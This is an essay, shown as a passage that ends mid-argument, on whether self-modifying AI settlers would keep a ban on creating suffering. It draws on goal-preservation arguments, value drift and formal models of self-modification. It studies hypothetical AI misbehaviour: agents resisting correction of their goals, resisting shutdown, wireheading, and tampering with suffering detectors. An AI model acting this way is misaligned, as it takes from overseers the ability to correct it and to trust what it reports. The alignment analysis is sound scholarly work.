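# Would Self-Modifying AI Settlers Keep a Ban on Suffering? Goal Preservation and Value Drift

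## Settlers, self-modification and a ban on suffering

An AI settler is an autonomous AI system, or a society of such systems, that travels to another star system and builds there without outside supervision. No such machine exists. Writers on the long-term future take the idea seriously because a machine that can mine, manufacture and launch needs to be sent from home only once, after which it can build more of its own kind at each star it reaches. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the likely result as a self-propagating expansion through the galaxy.

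Over millions of years, settlers of this sort would also repair, upgrade and replace their own hardware and software many times, and the system at work around the thousandth star might share little with the one that left the first. Even if the first settler sets out with a ban on creating suffering, the machines its descendants build might not keep it. Whether they would is mostly a question for philosophy and the theory of rational agents, although some experiments on current AI systems bear on it.

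### Why remote settlers must carry their own rules

On Earth, a government can deter crime by punishing it afterwards. This works poorly between stars because no signal travels faster than light. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so a settler there would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question. Across the Milky Way, roughly 100,000 light-years wide, the wait could reach 200,000 years. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an aggressor that conquers an occupied galaxy. The inhabitants of neighbouring galaxies may need millions of years to learn of the conquest and prepare a response, and each group would prefer to leave the effort of punishment to the others.

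The risk also grows with the number of settlements. JordanStone points out that even a tiny chance of disaster becomes a near certainty given enough time and enough actors who could cause it. Forethought applies the same reasoning to billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems that slowly diverge from their parent civilisations. But the argument assumes that the chance of failure stays above some fixed minimum. If settlers became more reliable fast enough, the total risk could remain small even over unlimited time.

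Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local. It proposes that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence with a narrow legal code and enough power over the colony to enforce it. The code would require colonists to respect property rights and forbid them from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. The nightwatchman would audit how the colony uses its computing power and let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman. Legitimate authorities could send it amendments to the code, which would arrive years or millennia after they were voted on.

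This solves the problem of distance, but it leaves open what would keep the nightwatchman to its code as the colony around it grew more capable. Forethought asks for 100% reliability and concedes that nobody can achieve it today. It would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Designers could instead build the rule into the settlers' own motives, without a separate guardian. Either way, some machine in the colony has to keep following the rule through every rewrite.

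### Why send a ban on suffering

A suffering prohibition is a rule settlers take with them that forbids torture and deliberately creating minds that suffer severely. It does not guarantee a universe free of pain, and settlers can still disagree about almost everything else.

The main argument for the ban is scale. If software can suffer, a settler with access to a star's energy could run enormous numbers of suffering minds. Forethought expects that a misguided or malevolent civilisation could cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming on Earth, and that the rest of the universe might be unable to stop it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that human values will shape a wave of colonisation, and thinks that even if they do, colonisation is more likely to raise total suffering than to lower it. He nevertheless advises people who share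 his concern to let others pursue space travel in exchange for stronger safety measures against suffering. A ban built into every settler would be one such measure.

People who give suffering less weight have a different reason to want the ban. JordanStone thinks that if someone sets off a disaster that destroys a galactic civilisation, the most likely motive is a wish to end astronomical suffering within it.

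The rule would also have to last for an unusually long time. Forethought considers letting the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of each other's reach, because a catastrophe in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. But Forethought adds that isolation would not prevent suffering. Torture in an isolated galaxy is just as bad for its victims, so the ban has to hold for as long as anyone there can build a mind. Forethought also acknowledges the danger of such a lasting rule. A code that is too broad and too hard to update could block moral progress, while rogue actors could evade or rewrite one that is too minimal or too easy to change.

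### A settler that must build its successor

A settler might arrive at a star carrying a ban on suffering. The ban's specification is the form in which its makers wrote it into the settler, which could be code, text, trained dispositions or a stored mind that interprets the rule. After mining the local planets and building an industry, the settler would have to produce a successor to go on to the next star. A successor is a later version, copy or offspring of an agent that acts in its place. Building one counts as self-modification, which covers any change an agent makes to its own code, trained parameters, memory or goals.

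Suppose that the most efficient way to train the minds that run the mines and factories is to make them suffer severely whenever they fail, so that a successor without the prohibition would get five per cent more output from the same star. Nobody knows whether anything like this would be true, and a mature technology might have no use for suffering at all. The example assumes a gain because the prohibition would be easier to keep if dropping it brought no benefit.

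The settler's successor faces the same choice at the next star, and so does every successor after it. If a hop of ten light-years at a tenth of the speed of light takes a century, and building an industry takes four more, a single line of settlers makes 2,000 handovers in a million years. Suppose that each handover preserves the prohibition with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and that nobody repairs a loss. The chance that the last settler in the line has the prohibition is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%. For at least even odds, the chance of loss at each handover must be no more than about 1 in 2,900. These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the handovers being independent. If the prohibition survives because the design is sound, a line that has kept it through the first hundred handovers will probably keep it through the next hundred.

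The settler's behavior at a handover depends partly on whether it holds the prohibition as a final goal, pursued for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, pursued as a means to some further end. A settler might refuse to torture because it cares about the minds it builds. It might instead refuse because torture would offend its trading partners, in which case it would lose that reason at the first star with no partners in range. The persistence of an agent's final goals is called goal-content integrity, and Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to protect it.

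AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still chose the goals, and Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about a system that could design its own successor unaided. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) similarly describes an industry in which AI agents write code and run experiments for the next generation, while people set the research priorities and judge the results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an assessment by the outside evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace and tentatively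 attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Unlike these systems, a settler would have no people nearby to decide what its successor is for.

### Corruption, abandonment and revision

Suppose the settler at the fortieth star runs a kind of mind that the first settler would have refused to build. Someone at home reading the records could explain this in three quite different ways.

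The value may have been corrupted, that is, altered without any agent choosing the change. A copying error might have deleted a clause from the definition of suffering, or centuries of learning might have shifted what the settler means by "mind". Engineers know how to deal with copying errors, but changes caused by learning are harder to prevent, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) explain in *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of how durable values could become once machines match human abilities. Digital error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly. But a program that runs correctly can still learn, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning may change them.

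The settlers may instead have given the value up because something else was more useful to them. Finnveden and colleagues see changes of this sort in human history. Agriculture led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchical political systems and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Such changes can happen because people switch to more useful practices, or because groups that already hold the useful values gain influence over the others. Among settlers, the first would be a deliberate decision to take the extra five per cent, made by an agent that fully understands the prohibition. The second could happen without any decision, if the lines that kept the prohibition grew more slowly than those that never had it or lost it by accident.

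The rule may also change because a settler has learned something. Suppose the first settler refused to build a class of minds because it suspected they would suffer, and better science later showed that they feel nothing. A successor that then builds them has revised the rule for a reason the first settler would accept if it saw the evidence. New reasons can also make the rule stricter, for instance when a successor discovers suffering in machines that its ancestors ran without suspecting any. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

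Value drift is a change in an agent's values that its earlier self would not endorse after seeing a fair account of the reasons. By this definition, corruption is normally drift, but a revision the earlier self would accept is not. Whether abandonment is drift depends on why the earlier settler held the prohibition. If it held the prohibition as a final goal, a five per cent gain in output would not persuade it to give the prohibition up, so doing so is drift. If it held the prohibition only as a means to good trade relations, it might well agree that the rule was no longer useful.

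In practice it may be hard to tell which of these has happened, partly because a settler that dropped the rule for the sake of output could describe its decision as moral progress. Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs of drift. The most obvious is open contradiction, where the original values are so clear that any sensible reader can see that the later agent's desires conflict with them. A subtler sign is that a short but faithful summary of the later agent's aims would convince the earlier, less-informed version that its descendant had broken a rule the earlier version never wanted broken. The third is arbitrariness, where the later agent's verdicts depend on the order in which it heard the arguments, or on something else that it considers irrelevant.

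The test by summary comes closest to the definition of drift, but an accurate summary may still leave out what matters. An earlier settler might quickly reject a conclusion that it would accept after a century of study. A line of settlers that applied the test strictly would therefore block some good revisions along with the drift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for preventing change could also suppress the results of reflection and learning.

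### Preservation or drift

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord describes it as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues instead define it by probability. A feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. They avoid the word "impossible" because it is unclear whether an agent "can" do something it will never want to do. The settler has the tools to delete the prohibition, but it will never want to if its values hold, so it is clearer to ask how likely the rule is to disappear. They admit that their definition puts a rash decision to fix the future in the same class as the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains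 open to changing its mind. The definition also covers a case in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and can never coordinate again, because the lack of a common authority is permanent even if every colony's values keep changing.

Some people expect a well-made ban on suffering to last, with settlers at the two-thousandth star still refusing to torture for the same reasons as settlers at the first. An agent that judges possible successors by its present values will tend to build one that shares them, and digital systems can store those values far more reliably than human societies have. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values without loss, even as whole minds that could be restarted to judge a new case, and to build institutions that faithfully pursue those values for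 millions and plausibly trillions of years. They consider the argument about storage solid and the arguments about aligning AI systems and preventing drift less certain. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume an institution that dominates its civilisation and can supervise, test and reset its own AI systems.

Others expect values to drift. A settler has to learn in order to survive, and what it learns may change the concepts its makers used to write the rule. Each settlement develops on its own, too far from the others for any of them to correct it in time, and Forethought assumes that star systems will diverge from their parent civilisations. JordanStone lists gradual value drift as one way a galactic civilisation could lose its moral worth, though he puts only a 10% chance on societal collapse or loss of value being a real threat on that scale. Finnveden and colleagues include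 a starker scenario among rival pictures of the future, in which Darwinian pressures drive intelligent life to spread through the stars and evolve rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness. Settlers that took the extra five per cent would then have an advantage.

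## Why an agent would protect its own goals

A settler considering whether to delete its ban on suffering would judge the change by its current values. If it still objects to torture, it will count the torture its successors would commit as a reason to keep the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would lead him to kill. He also knows that he would be content with the result after taking the pill, but that gives him no reason to take it now.

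The refusal depends on Gandhi knowing what the pill does. If he mistook it for a headache remedy, he might swallow it and become a killer, although nothing in his values favoured the change. A settler could make the same mistake when installing a new version of itself.

### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument a general form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings the following year. By a "drive" he means a tendency that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He presented the main steps in a ten-minute talk in March 2008 and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

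He broadly defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. The argument does not depend on what the goal is or how the system works, and his example is a robot that only wants to play chess. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can also change its own software and hardware, and these changes affect everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would permanently improve its play, but a change that subtly altered its goals could make it behave badly from then on, by its present standards. The system will therefore think carefully before it modifies itself, and will want to understand its own workings first. It will also want to state its goals clearly, because its designers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. Its later versions will modify themselves too, and they can reliably serve its present goals only if they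 know what those goals are.

In economics, a utility function gives every outcome a number according to how desirable the agent finds it. By the expected utility theorem, an agent that does not act as if it were maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without ending up anywhere better. Competitors and natural selection remove such weaknesses only when somebody is exploiting them. A machine that can inspect its own design can look for all of them, and Omohundro expects it to remove them whenever this takes few enough resources.

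An agent with an explicit utility function has a strong reason to protect it. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would destroy what it had cared about. The agent judges such a change by its current utility function, so its best plan is almost always to keep that function.

Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to try to prevent self-modification. If designers blocked a system's access to its own code, a sufficiently intelligent system would look for a way around the block. If they gave it a revulsion to editing its code, it might build other agents to run the edited version, or add a new layer of software and edit that. A settler would find it even easier to get around such limits, because it has to build successors anyway. If he is right, a ban is safer with a settler that cares about suffering than with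 one that is only blocked from editing the ban.

The exact content of the settler's goal also matters. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can stop playing chess and raise the number directly. AI researchers call this failure wireheading. Similarly, a settler whose goal was to keep its suffering detectors at zero could disconnect the detectors. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a wireheading machine has not changed its goal, and that its makers were mistaken about what the goal was. A settler with the detector goal could pass it on perfectly to every successor, and none of them would object to torture that the detectors missed.

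### Bostrom's shorter version

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) reaches the same conclusion in fewer steps. An agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument does not require the agent to have a tidy utility function, and Bostrom sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never meets a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, may find the repair not worth the effort. A settler alone at a star would meet few agents who could exploit it this way, so its values could stay as untidy as human ones for a long time, and it would still have a reason to protect them.

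Goal-content integrity is one example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent's reason to protect a goal therefore doesn't depend on whether the goal is good. A settler that enjoyed torture would have as much reason to preserve its values as one that forbade it, and a settler with a badly written ban would have a reason to resist having it corrected.

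The argument covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. It gives no reason to expect that a settler that refrains from torture only to please its trading partners will keep doing so. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity in a sense more fundamental than survival for software agents, because they can switch bodies and make exact copies of themselves. They might swap memories, download skills and redesign their personalities so freely that it would make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. A settler whose final goal was to prevent torture could accept being dismantled if a successor with the same goal took its place.

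People often let their values change, which might seem to make them a counterexample. Bostrom suggests that they often do not know precisely what their final goals are, so an apparent change may be a discovery of what they already valued. He accepts that some changes are real, but a person's existing values can support such a change. For example, someone who decides to have a child may foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they do not particularly like children now. They may want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the change with it.

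### When changing a goal would serve it

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, including for agents that have goals about their own goals. Omohundro describes an agent whose utility is the length of time that its stored utility function equals zero. The best way for it to maximise this is to rewrite the stored function to zero, though he doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. Bostrom gives a more natural example, an agent with a final goal of being motivated by certain values, such as compassion. A settler of this kind might rewrite itself to care more about suffering than its makers intended.

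An agent might also delete part of its goals to save space. Bostrom thinks it has a reason to do so when storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will make a difference. A short written ban would take up almost no space, but a stored mind that interprets the ban would take up more, and a settler might consider discarding that mind during a long voyage on which it creates no minds. A settler that planned for the next star, however, would expect to need the interpreter there.

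The other exceptions involve other agents. Those agents may have preferences about an agent's goals, which it may want to satisfy or frustrate. The agent may also lose valuable deals if potential partners do not trust it. Bostrom suggests that such an agent could make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify this. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher example, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and shows the new utility function to a possible attacker.

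Miller and colleagues give three conditions for these strategic changes, which they expect to cover most cases. The AI must expect the change to produce better results by its old utility function. It must care how other agents will treat it. And those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function, or they would not respond to the change.

In one example, an AI wants a person called Alice to play "Nice" rather than "Mean" in a game, and promises her a reward if she does. The AI would rather pay the reward and have Alice play Nice than pay nothing and have her play Mean. But once she has played Nice, it gains nothing by paying. Alice foresees that it won't pay, so she plays Mean. If the AI could visibly rewrite itself to dislike breaking its word, Alice would trust it and play Nice, and the AI would do better by its original goals.

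A good reputation could sometimes serve the same purpose, but Miller and colleagues point out that self-modification makes reputation less reliable. An AI that cheated could afterwards rewrite itself to win back trust, so it has less to lose by cheating. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow discusses another possibility, "resolute" choice, in *Instrumental Divergence*, a 2024 paper on which goals rational agents would share. A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and follows it even when a later step no longer looks best by itself. If Alice could tell that the AI was resolute, it could make her a credible promise without changing its goals.

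A goal change made for strategic reasons could be permanent. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and fears that its programmers will turn it off. It rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. To protect its new goals, it even searches itself for hidden code that its earlier self might have planted to reverse the change.

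The same AI makes itself strongly averse to giving in to blackmail, and lets potential blackmailers see the change. A settler that hates suffering could find this useful, because an enemy might threaten to torture a million minds unless the settler handed over its star. It could adopt the aversion and still keep its ban. But suppose a stronger neighbour offers to free a billion suffering minds if the settler deletes its ban and tortures a thousand. If the settler's goal is to minimise suffering everywhere, and the neighbour can verify the deletion, the settler meets all three conditions for accepting. This would not count as value drift, because the earlier settler would endorse the change.

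A settler alone at its star has nobody to bargain with. Miller and colleagues expect an AI to keep its utility function if it is by far the most powerful agent in its environment, but to give up almost all of it if it is among closely matched rivals that are all struggling to survive.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Gandhi judges the pill by his present values and knows how it would change his behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show what happens when an agent does only one of these things, or neither.

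At each step, the agent in the model takes an action and receives an observation, and both become part of its history. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action given the history so far. Its utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. This setup is standard in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to earn a high total score. Everitt and colleagues then add a second part to every action, which selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any such change at any time.

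They compare three kinds of agent. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the histories after the first three steps, and let u₁ be the agent's present utility function. The action at the first step selects u₂, the action at the second selects u₃, and so on. In simplified notation, the agents maximise the following totals:

- **Hedonistic:** E_same[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]
- **Ignorant:** E_same[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]
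- **Realistic:** E_real[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. In E_same, the agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. In E_real, it recognises that a new policy may choose different actions. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility functions it will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account how a rewrite would change its behaviour.

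A settler with a suffering prohibition might have a utility function u₁ that gives 1 for each step without suffering and 0 for any other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a settler that keeps u₁ and never causes suffering gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It could instead use the first step to install a function that gives 1 whatever happens. The new version would lose no utility by torturing, so suppose it tortures at every later step for the extra five per cent of output.

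The realistic settler scores the first step 1 and every later step 0, so it values the rewrite at 1 and refuses. The hedonistic settler values the rewrite at 10 because the new function gives every step the maximum score, with or without torture. The ignorant settler also values it at 10, because it wrongly expects to keep avoiding torture afterward.

With these numbers the hedonistic settler is indifferent, since it can also get 10 by keeping the rule. Any chance of breaking the rule by accident would make it prefer the rewrite. For example, if even a careful settler accidentally causes suffering in one step out of twenty, keeping the rule is worth only 9.5 on average.

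| Type of settler | Keep the rule, no accidents | Rewrite, no accidents | Keep the rule, with accidents | Rewrite, with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Realistic | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.95 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each type. Their Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent values no policy more than one that gives it a constant utility of 1. They describe a chess-playing AI that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses the bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The AI then has no reason to play well, and at worst it cares only about surviving and preventing anyone from changing the function back.

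Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 15) that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at some step. An ignorant settler would not try to delete its ban, but it would not try to keep it either, and could delete it by accident. They expect this flaw in agents whose designers assumed that an agent's actions could never affect the agent itself.

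Theorem 16 is the formal counterpart of Omohundro's conclusion. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function, u₁. The proof starts with a policy that is optimal by u₁ today and whose choices include tomorrow's policy. If a candidate would act worse than the original policy after even one possible observation, its expected score is lower, because the agent gives every observation some chance of occurring. Today's policy won't choose that candidate, so tomorrow's policy is optimal too, and the same reasoning applies on each later day. In principle, the result would hold for any number of handovers, including 2,000.

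Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, including those that choose at random between equally good actions. Their guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so a successor might respond terribly to situations that should never arise.

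They also admit that it is nearly true by definition that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function. Most of the uncertainty lies in the assumptions that the agent knows what each modification will do and that nobody else can modify it. They don't show that the agent will leave its inputs alone. The chess AI could still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins, just as a settler might tamper with its suffering detectors.

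A settler is unlikely to know exactly what every upgrade will do, so even a realistic one may risk losing its ban. Suppose that an upgrade would end all accidental suffering from the next step onwards, but has a probability p of erasing the ban. Refusing it is worth 9.5. Accepting it is worth 0.95 for the present step plus 9 × (1 − p) for the rest, which is more than 9.5 if p is below 5%. The settler would then be right, by its own values, to take a 4% risk of losing the ban. But for the ban to have even odds of surviving 2,000 handovers, the risk at each one would have to be less than a hundredth of that. Caring about the ban therefore does not ensure that a settler will be cautious enough to preserve it over a million years. The settler would also need a very reliable way to predict what its successors will do.

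A realistic settler might remove abilities that its makers wanted it to have. Everitt and colleagues note that if the makers intend its utility function to change as it learns, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also give up exploration, which means trying actions that look worse than the best-known option in order to learn from them. A settler that stopped exploring might never find out that some of its machines suffer.

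### The timing problem

Everitt and colleagues show how a realistic agent would behave, but an agent might be rational without being realistic in their sense. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing those ends for good reasons. The case for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it can pursue the old goal as well as ever until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

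In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She knows this but does not press it. She paints on the first day, while she still wants a blue wall, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants one. The paper's three authors say there is no time at which Marian is instrumentally irrational.

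The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she can see that it will not be. Keeping her goal is a necessary means to finishing the wall, and she has failed to take it.

Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this reply and call it the delay objection. They agree that an agent is normally irrational if it makes sure that it will later lack the means to its goal, as Marian would if she threw away the second day's paint. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. They argue that abandoning the goal cannot make Marian fail to achieve it while she still has it, and that once she has abandoned it, leaving the wall unpainted is not a failure on her part. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it later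 counts as failing to achieve that goal. Marian fails to take those means on the first day, whatever she wants on the second.

The critic's answer is convincing if Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on caring about it. Southan, Ward and Semler also discuss a different kind of goal. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. It is hard to see what has gone wrong, perhaps because most people want to eat cake tomorrow only if they will still want it then. A ban on suffering is more like Marian's goal. Torture is just as bad for its victims when the torturer has stopped objecting to it, and a settler that cares about the victims will see this in advance.

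Southan defines a goal more broadly, as an end that an agent intends to bring about. He thinks that a superintelligence could have goals without anything like human desire or well-being, so abandoning one would leave no desire frustrated. Another participant objected that people usually take a goal to include the motivating force of a desire, and Southan agreed that he needed to say more about this. He claims only that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. He does not predict that AI systems will do so, and he accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

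One participant in the same discussion expressed the disagreement with two formulas. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the future states of the world, V₀ the agent's values today, and V₁, V₂ and so on its values at those later times. An agent that judges the future by today's values maximises the expected total of V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, while one that judges each moment by the values it will have then maximises the expected total of V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …. The first protects its values for the same reason as the realistic settler. The second, like the hedonistic settler, would like to acquire values that are very easy to satisfy. Southan replied that the paper assumes neither formula. If so, a perfectly means-rational settler might either keep the ban or drop it, and predicting which would require knowing which values it uses to judge the future.

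Whether an agent protects its goals may also depend on how far ahead it looks. Several participants thought that the timing problem arises only for very short-sighted agents, although Southan denied this. One participant described an AI that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. Its best plan is to gather materials, then make the paperclips. If it looks only two steps ahead, and killing would not help with the second step, it loses nothing by dropping its objection to killing during the first. A settler that planned only as far as the end of its voyage might likewise drop its ban on suffering, and then arrive at a star where torture was useful.

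### What this predicts about settlers

In the same exchange, Southan accepted that AI systems may well have preferences that lead them to protect their values, particularly if they resemble people or current systems. He objected that Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to make a stronger claim, one that would apply even to a superintelligence unlike anything we know. The weaker claim could be enough for settlers, because their makers can try to decide what the first settler values and how it judges its successors.

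Gallow also finds some support for the general claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what she would probably do if her desires were random. Keeping her goals is not always her best option. In one case, Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead, so she could keep her present goal only by never acting on it. But in many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he considers a choice between two outcomes, A and B, where a change of desires would make Sia choose B. The change makes no difference to what she gets if she already prefers B, but if she prefers A, she does better by keeping her desires.

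Gallow shows that this tendency remains even if Sia also cares about the change itself. She can end up with A and her old desires, B and her old desires, or B and new desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. A tendency that weak would not last ten handovers, let alone 2,000. But a settler's makers would not choose its desires at random, and a realistic settler that wants a future without suffering compares 10 with 1.

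Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one. Similarly, a settler might benefit from a successor that shares its ban and still decide that a thorough check isn't worth the effort. How much effort it will put into checking depends on how strongly it cares about suffering compared with everything else it wants. Suppose it values a step without suffering at 1 and a step of normal output at w. An extra five per cent of output is then worth 0.05w, which exceeds 1 if w is more than 20. A settler with w above 20 would torture for the extra output without any change in its goals.

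Sharadin raises a more basic doubt in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He says these arguments need an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He finds that neither of the two existing accounts he considers, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the claim that almost any superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Goal preservation requires less, since a settler only has to believe that its successors are less likely to torture if they share its objection to torture, and in most circumstances this is plainly true.

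The arguments therefore suggest that a settler will not knowingly give up its ban if it judges the whole future by its present values, gives the ban enough weight, understands what the rewrite would do and cannot gain more by its own standards through a bargain. These conditions make deliberate abandonment less likely, but they do not prevent copying errors or protect against a successor that the settler has misjudged. The prediction also assumes that the settler wants to prevent torture by its successors. A settler with only a rule against committing torture itself might see no reason to stop them.

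## Whether a ban is protected in the same way as a goal

The argument for goal preservation works for agents that care how the future turns out. But a ban on torture may only restrict a settler's own actions, in which case the settler could obey it even if all of its successors tortured.

A commenter named Jeremy described the difference between a goal and a ban in the online discussion of Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), a post on why AI alignment may be hard. He argued that an AI that wants more human lives will build a successor that wants them too, but an AI that only objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily pass the objection on. He compared the objection to a person's disgust at picking up insects. The person may not want to lose the disgust, but will happily find or build someone else to do it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not remove this difficulty, because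 a realistic agent's utility function may ignore what its successors do.

The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side-constraints", meaning that they limit what anyone may do and are not goals to promote. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates this with a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people. A goal of minimizing innocent deaths would give him a reason to carry out the execution, but if the victim's rights are a side-constraint, he may not, even though more people will die.

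Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong however good their consequences. Many of the duties in these theories are agent-relative, meaning they give one agent a reason to act without necessarily giving anyone else the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that they require each of us to "keep our own moral house in order". They do not require us to minimise wrongdoing in general, or even our own future wrongdoing. So a settler with such a duty might have no reason to preserve the duty in its successor, even if it regarded that successor as its future self.

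A prohibition on suffering could take at least three forms: a goal of minimising suffering everywhere, a personal ban on causing suffering, or a creation ban, which also forbids building agents that will cause it.

### One choice under three rules

Suppose a settler can build either of two successors. One would keep the ban and produce 100 units of output. The other would lack the ban, produce 110 units and later torture a thousand minds. The settler knows all this, and it prefers more output when choosing among options its own ban allows.

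A settler whose goal is to minimise suffering builds the successor that produces 100 units. But suppose a distant colony is about to torture a million minds, and only the more productive successor could grow fast enough to stop it. With the same goal, the settler would now build that successor, even though it tortures a thousand minds, because a million would otherwise be tortured. The settler would even torture the thousand itself if that were the only way to save the million. It has kept its goal, but the goal does not work as a ban on torture.

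A personal ban would stop the settler itself from torturing the thousand. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a rule of this kind in a constitution for a "deontological agent", an AI that may not violate a moral constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others. Critics call this the paradox of deontology, because if torture is so bad, it seems strange to forbid one act of torture that would prevent many.

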